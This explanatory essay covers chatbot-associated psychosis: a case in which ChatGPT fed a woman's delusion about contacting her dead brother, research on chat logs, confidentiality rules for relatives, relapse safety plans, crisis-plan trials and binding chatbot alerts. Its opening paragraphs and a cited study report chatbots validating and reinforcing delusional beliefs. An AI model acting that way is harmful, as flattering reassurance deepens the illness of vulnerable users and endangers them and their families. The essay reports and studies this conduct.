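Her logs showed that both she and ChatGPT had played a more active part. She gave it details about her brother and urged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it couldn't replace him and that a full download of his consciousness wasn't possible. But it also listed traces he had left online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. Pierre and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had clearly helped her delusions form.

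The logs mainly helped to explain how her delusion grew, which could be useful to her if she is tempted to start a similar conversation again. They didn't establish which illness she had. The hospital discharged her after seven days with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis" and a note to rule out bipolar disorder. Pierre and colleagues think her admissions fit either a brief psychotic disorder or mania brought on partly by lack of sleep.

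Three months later the delusion returned. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had lost sleep while travelling by air. She was using ChatGPT heavily again, but the newer model was "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions arose largely without its encouragement. A relative checking her chats for bad replies might have found little to worry about, and would have been better warned by knowing that she was losing sleep.

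### Can logs show that someone is becoming ill?

*Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) describes a plan by UCSF and Stanford University to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. The researchers want to know, for example, whether people write more or choose different words when they are manic or depressed. By autumn 2026, UCSF was inviting patients at its psychiatric clinics to send in their logs. The researchers don't appear to have published any results yet.

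*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports on a separate study of 19 users, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. But a study of people who are already delusional can't show which signs distinguish them from everyone else. The UCSF study is more likely to find those signs because it includes patients with different illnesses and has their medical records. It will probably miss some of the most secretive patients, who are unlikely to volunteer their chats.

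Sarma hopes companies could use such signs to restrict access to a chatbot or, for children, to alert parents. For adults, alerting someone they have chosen might be gentler than restricting access. A person who suddenly loses their chatbot at two in the morning may have nobody else to talk to, and their family still wouldn't know anything was wrong.

### What may a clinician hear from relatives, and tell them?

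Confidentiality restricts what a doctor may reveal to a patient's relatives, but the doctor can still listen to them. Relatives often believe it stops the doctor from talking to them at all. The US health department says the privacy law HIPAA doesn't prevent clinicians from hearing a family's concerns. In the UK, the General Medical Council told doctors in its 2017 guidance not to refuse to listen on grounds of confidentiality.

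A wife can phone her husband's psychiatrist and report that he has slept three hours a night since Sunday and thinks a chatbot has chosen him for a mission. The psychiatrist may be unable to confirm even that he is a patient, but can act on what she says. The husband may find out about the call, since the British guidance advises doctors to warn relatives that they might have to tell the patient. If she read his chats without permission, she may prefer to describe what she has seen at home.

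HIPAA also allows more sharing than many families expect. If the patient is present and able to decide, a clinician may give a relative involved in the patient's care information relevant to that role, provided the patient agrees, doesn't object when given the chance, or seems from the circumstances not to object. If the patient is absent or incapacitated, the clinician may share such information when it is in the patient's best interests. Even if the patient objects, the clinician may warn someone who can help prevent a serious and imminent threat to the patient or others.

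A psychiatrist could therefore ask a wife to lock away a gun without repeating what her husband told ChatGPT about their marriage. HIPAA permits these disclosures but doesn't require them. State law may be stricter, and separate rules protect psychotherapy notes and many addiction treatment records.

In some American states, a clinician also has a duty to protect other people. The best-known case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her, and he later killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient. Other states have different rules. The Texas Supreme Court, for example, declined to create such a duty in 1999.

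In 2004 a California appeals court held that a patient's threat could trigger the duty even if the therapist heard about it from the patient's family. So if a father tells his son's therapist that the son told a chatbot he would kill a former girlfriend, the therapist might have a legal reason to act. The duty doesn't extend to suicide in the same way. In 1978 another California appeals court refused to require a psychiatrist to warn the parents of a suicidal patient, though the psychiatrist still had to treat the patient competently.

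British guidance depends heavily on whether the patient has mental capacity. The General Medical Council says that if an adult with capacity refuses to let doctors share information, they should usually respect that refusal when nobody else is at risk, even if the adult could die as a result. But the health department for England and several professional bodies point out, in a consensus statement updated in 2021, that someone at imminent risk of suicide may lack capacity. In that case, clinicians can tell the family what they need to know if that is in the person's best interests.

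This relies heavily on a judgment that a doctor may have to make in a few minutes. The statement also encourages clinicians to ask patients early on whom they would like to involve, which is better for everyone. A patient could agree to let his sister hear about missed medication and sleepless nights but not about his love life. A clinician can explain the choice, write down the limits and ask again at the next visit.

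### A plan for the next episode

Patients who have already had one episode can also plan how an AI system should respond if they become unwell again. Morrin and colleagues proposed ways to do this in a 2025 preprint and then in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2026. *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) gives the fullest public description. The patient, ideally with a clinician, writes a digital safety plan that lists past delusional themes and early warning signs, and gives the AI permission "to gently intervene" if they return. The plan may also include a message from the patient to their future self.

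Suppose Paul is 41 and has bipolar disorder. Twice, while manic, he has become convinced that he had found a secret pattern in share prices. His plan might read as follows.

> When I'm ill, I think I have found a pattern in share prices. I sleep less than four hours and write very long messages. If this happens, don't help me with the pattern. Ask when I last slept and show me this: "Paul, you have felt this sure twice before, and both times you lost money. Call Anna before you move any money."

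In Sapatkin's account, clinicians help write the plan, while families receive educational material about the risks and benefits of AI. That gives Paul's wife, Anna, a fairly small role. Morrin and colleagues also want developers to build escalation protocols, which could alert a relative or the care team, but the patient would have to decide whom to alert and what to tell them. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025) discusses a similar idea, in which users describe their own warning signs and ask for extra reality-checking or a nudge to speak to someone they trust.

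Paul could put most of this into a chatbot's custom instructions today, but he could also delete it in seconds or open another app that doesn't have it. The message from his well self might not work either, because when manic he could easily explain it away by telling himself that he hadn't yet seen the full pattern when he wrote it. The plan would also give a technology company a summary of his psychiatric history. The preprint version of *Delusions by design?* calls for urgent trials of these tools, and nobody appears to have published one.

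Even a relapse plan that works well will miss many people, because few people write one before they have ever been ill. In Bergson and colleagues' study, 17 of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode. *The Agony of Opacity* suggests inviting all users to describe their wishes. That may also make the subject less shameful, but people who have never been psychotic will struggle to list their warning signs, though they could name someone to call.

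A plan can also limit access to the chatbot. While the man in Shah and Morrin's report was detained in hospital, his care plan included "no ChatGPT". His doctors recognised that this restricted his right to receive information under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They considered it justified because he lacked capacity to decide about chatbot use and the restriction was temporary and regularly reviewed. Once he went home and could reflect on what had happened, the restriction continued with his consent.

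Kumari and Otermans (2026) argue in *Chatbot psychosis* that restricting chatbot use is unlikely to work well as a general response, because chatbots are now part of everyday life. They are probably right about the general public. A short ban for one very ill man is easier to defend, especially if he later agrees that it helped.

### Do advance statements work?

Psychiatric patients recorded their wishes for future crises long before chatbots existed. According to *Psychiatric advance directives facilitated by peer workers among people with mental illness*, the documents they use differ in legal force and in who helps write them. A psychiatric advance directive is primarily a legal document, while a joint crisis plan is an agreement between the patient and the clinical team, often reached with the help of an independent person.

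Researchers have mostly tested whether such documents reduce compulsory admission to hospital. An English pilot trial published in 2004 had very encouraging results. The *CRIMSON* protocol (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2010) described joint crisis plans as the only intervention shown to reduce compulsory treatment in this way, and set out a larger trial to repeat the result. *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* (Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues, 2014) compared plans that Dutch patients wrote with a clinician to plans that others wrote with a patient advocate. *Psychiatric advance directives for people living with schizophrenia* describes a French trial that used trained peer workers and invited patients to name a healthcare agent and share the document with that person.

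| Trial, with year of main results | People | Compulsory admission with a plan | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pilot, 2004 | 160 | 13% | 27% |
| CRIMSON, England, 2013 | 569 | 18% | 20% |
| Netherlands, 2014 (court-ordered admissions only) | 212 | 10% with a clinician, 16% with an advocate | 26% |
| France, 2022 | 394 | 27% | 40% |

The largest trial, CRIMSON, found no clear benefit, possibly because clinicians didn't always take the plans seriously. *Advance decision-making in mental health* reports that clinicians' engagement varied, and that some thought they already shared decisions with patients or doubted that patients' choices would be realistic. The Dutch plans seemed to reduce court-ordered admissions but not emergency compulsory ones. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* describes a review of six trials of shared decision-making, including crisis plans, that found only a weak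 link with fewer compulsory admissions.

The French result is the most encouraging for families. If it holds elsewhere, offering help with a directive would prevent a compulsory admission for about one person in eight over a year. But the trial can't separate the effect of naming an agent from the effect of time with a peer worker who had been through something similar. None of these trials tested an alert from a chatbot, so they are at best indirect evidence that one would help.

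Even in research projects, only around 30% to 50% of eligible people complete an advance decision document, according to *Advance decision-making in mental health*. More people complete one when a trained person helps them than when they receive only written information, and peers seem to help about as well as clinicians. A chatbot company that only puts a form in its settings should expect a much lower completion rate.

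### When a manic man cancels the alert

In March, while he is well, Paul goes further than his safety plan. He agrees with Anna and his psychiatrist that his chatbot should alert her if he writes about the share pattern or chats past three in the morning for several nights. This alert is imaginary, as no well-known chatbot offers one. In October he is sleeping three hours a night and feels wonderful. He tells the chatbot that he will remortgage the house to invest in the pattern, then removes Anna as the alert contact because she has "never believed in him". Should she still get the alert?

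An agreement he couldn't cancel would be a Ulysses contract. The name comes from Homer's hero, who wanted to hear the Sirens and told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him.

The case for holding Paul to his agreement is that he expected to object later. When he made it in March, he could remember what mania was like and compare it with being well. If an objection in October is enough to cancel the alert, the agreement will fail in the situation he made it for. The alert is also a small intrusion. Anna would get one message, without his chats, and he could lose the house if she doesn't get it.

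A survey of 565 people with bipolar disorder in the UK, published by Gergel and colleagues in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2021, found that 82% supported the idea of a document, written in advance, that could bind them to treatment during an episode, mostly because their thinking became distorted when they were ill. About 12% rejected it. Support for a binding alert might be higher still, because a text to a spouse is far less intrusive than compulsory treatment, though people may trust a chatbot company less than a psychiatrist.

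But Paul may simply have changed his mind. He might have discovered in September that Anna was having an affair, and people with bipolar disorder leave their partners for ordinary reasons too. Mania doesn't always remove capacity, and a company can't reliably assess capacity from messages. The man in Shah and Morrin's report was still mildly manic when doctors at a second hospital judged that he had capacity to refuse his antipsychotic. If they had treated his refusal as just another symptom, they would have overruled him, but he stopped taking the drug against their advice and recovered.

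A binding alert could also trap a woman whose controlling husband calls her attempt to leave the arrangement a sign of illness. Trusted Contact avoids this because users can remove the contact at any time. And Paul could evade a binding alert by switching to another chatbot.

Whether such a promise is legally binding depends on the jurisdiction. Washington State lets people choose, when they sign a mental health directive, whether they will be able to revoke it while incapacitated. Dutch law allows patients to agree in advance to compulsory care in circumstances they describe, though a court must authorise it. In England and Wales, people can use an advance decision to refuse treatment, but not to require somebody to send an alert. If Paul lost capacity there, anyone making a decision for him would still have to consider what he wrote in March.

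Washington's approach seems best for chatbots because Paul would decide, while he is well, whether he can cancel the oversight when he is unwell. Unless he chooses otherwise, he should be able to cancel. He should make this choice without Anna in the room, though others can help him think it through, as in supported decision-making.

Even if Paul chooses to be bound, the app shouldn't keep watching him against his will for weeks. It could stop as soon as he cancels and send Anna and his psychiatrist one last message, stating only that he has ended the arrangement. The psychiatrist could then try to see him within a day or two. If Paul has capacity, his decision stands, however unwise it looks. If he lacks it, the psychiatrist can follow the March agreement and tell Anna enough to protect him and their home. Someone who is afraid of a partner could have the last message go only to the clinic.

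This overrides Paul once, and he may be furious. It also depends on Paul turning up and on a psychiatrist having time to see him, and many clinics have waiting lists. But Anna can phone the clinic without waiting for an alert. She lives with him, and by October she has probably noticed that he isn't sleeping.
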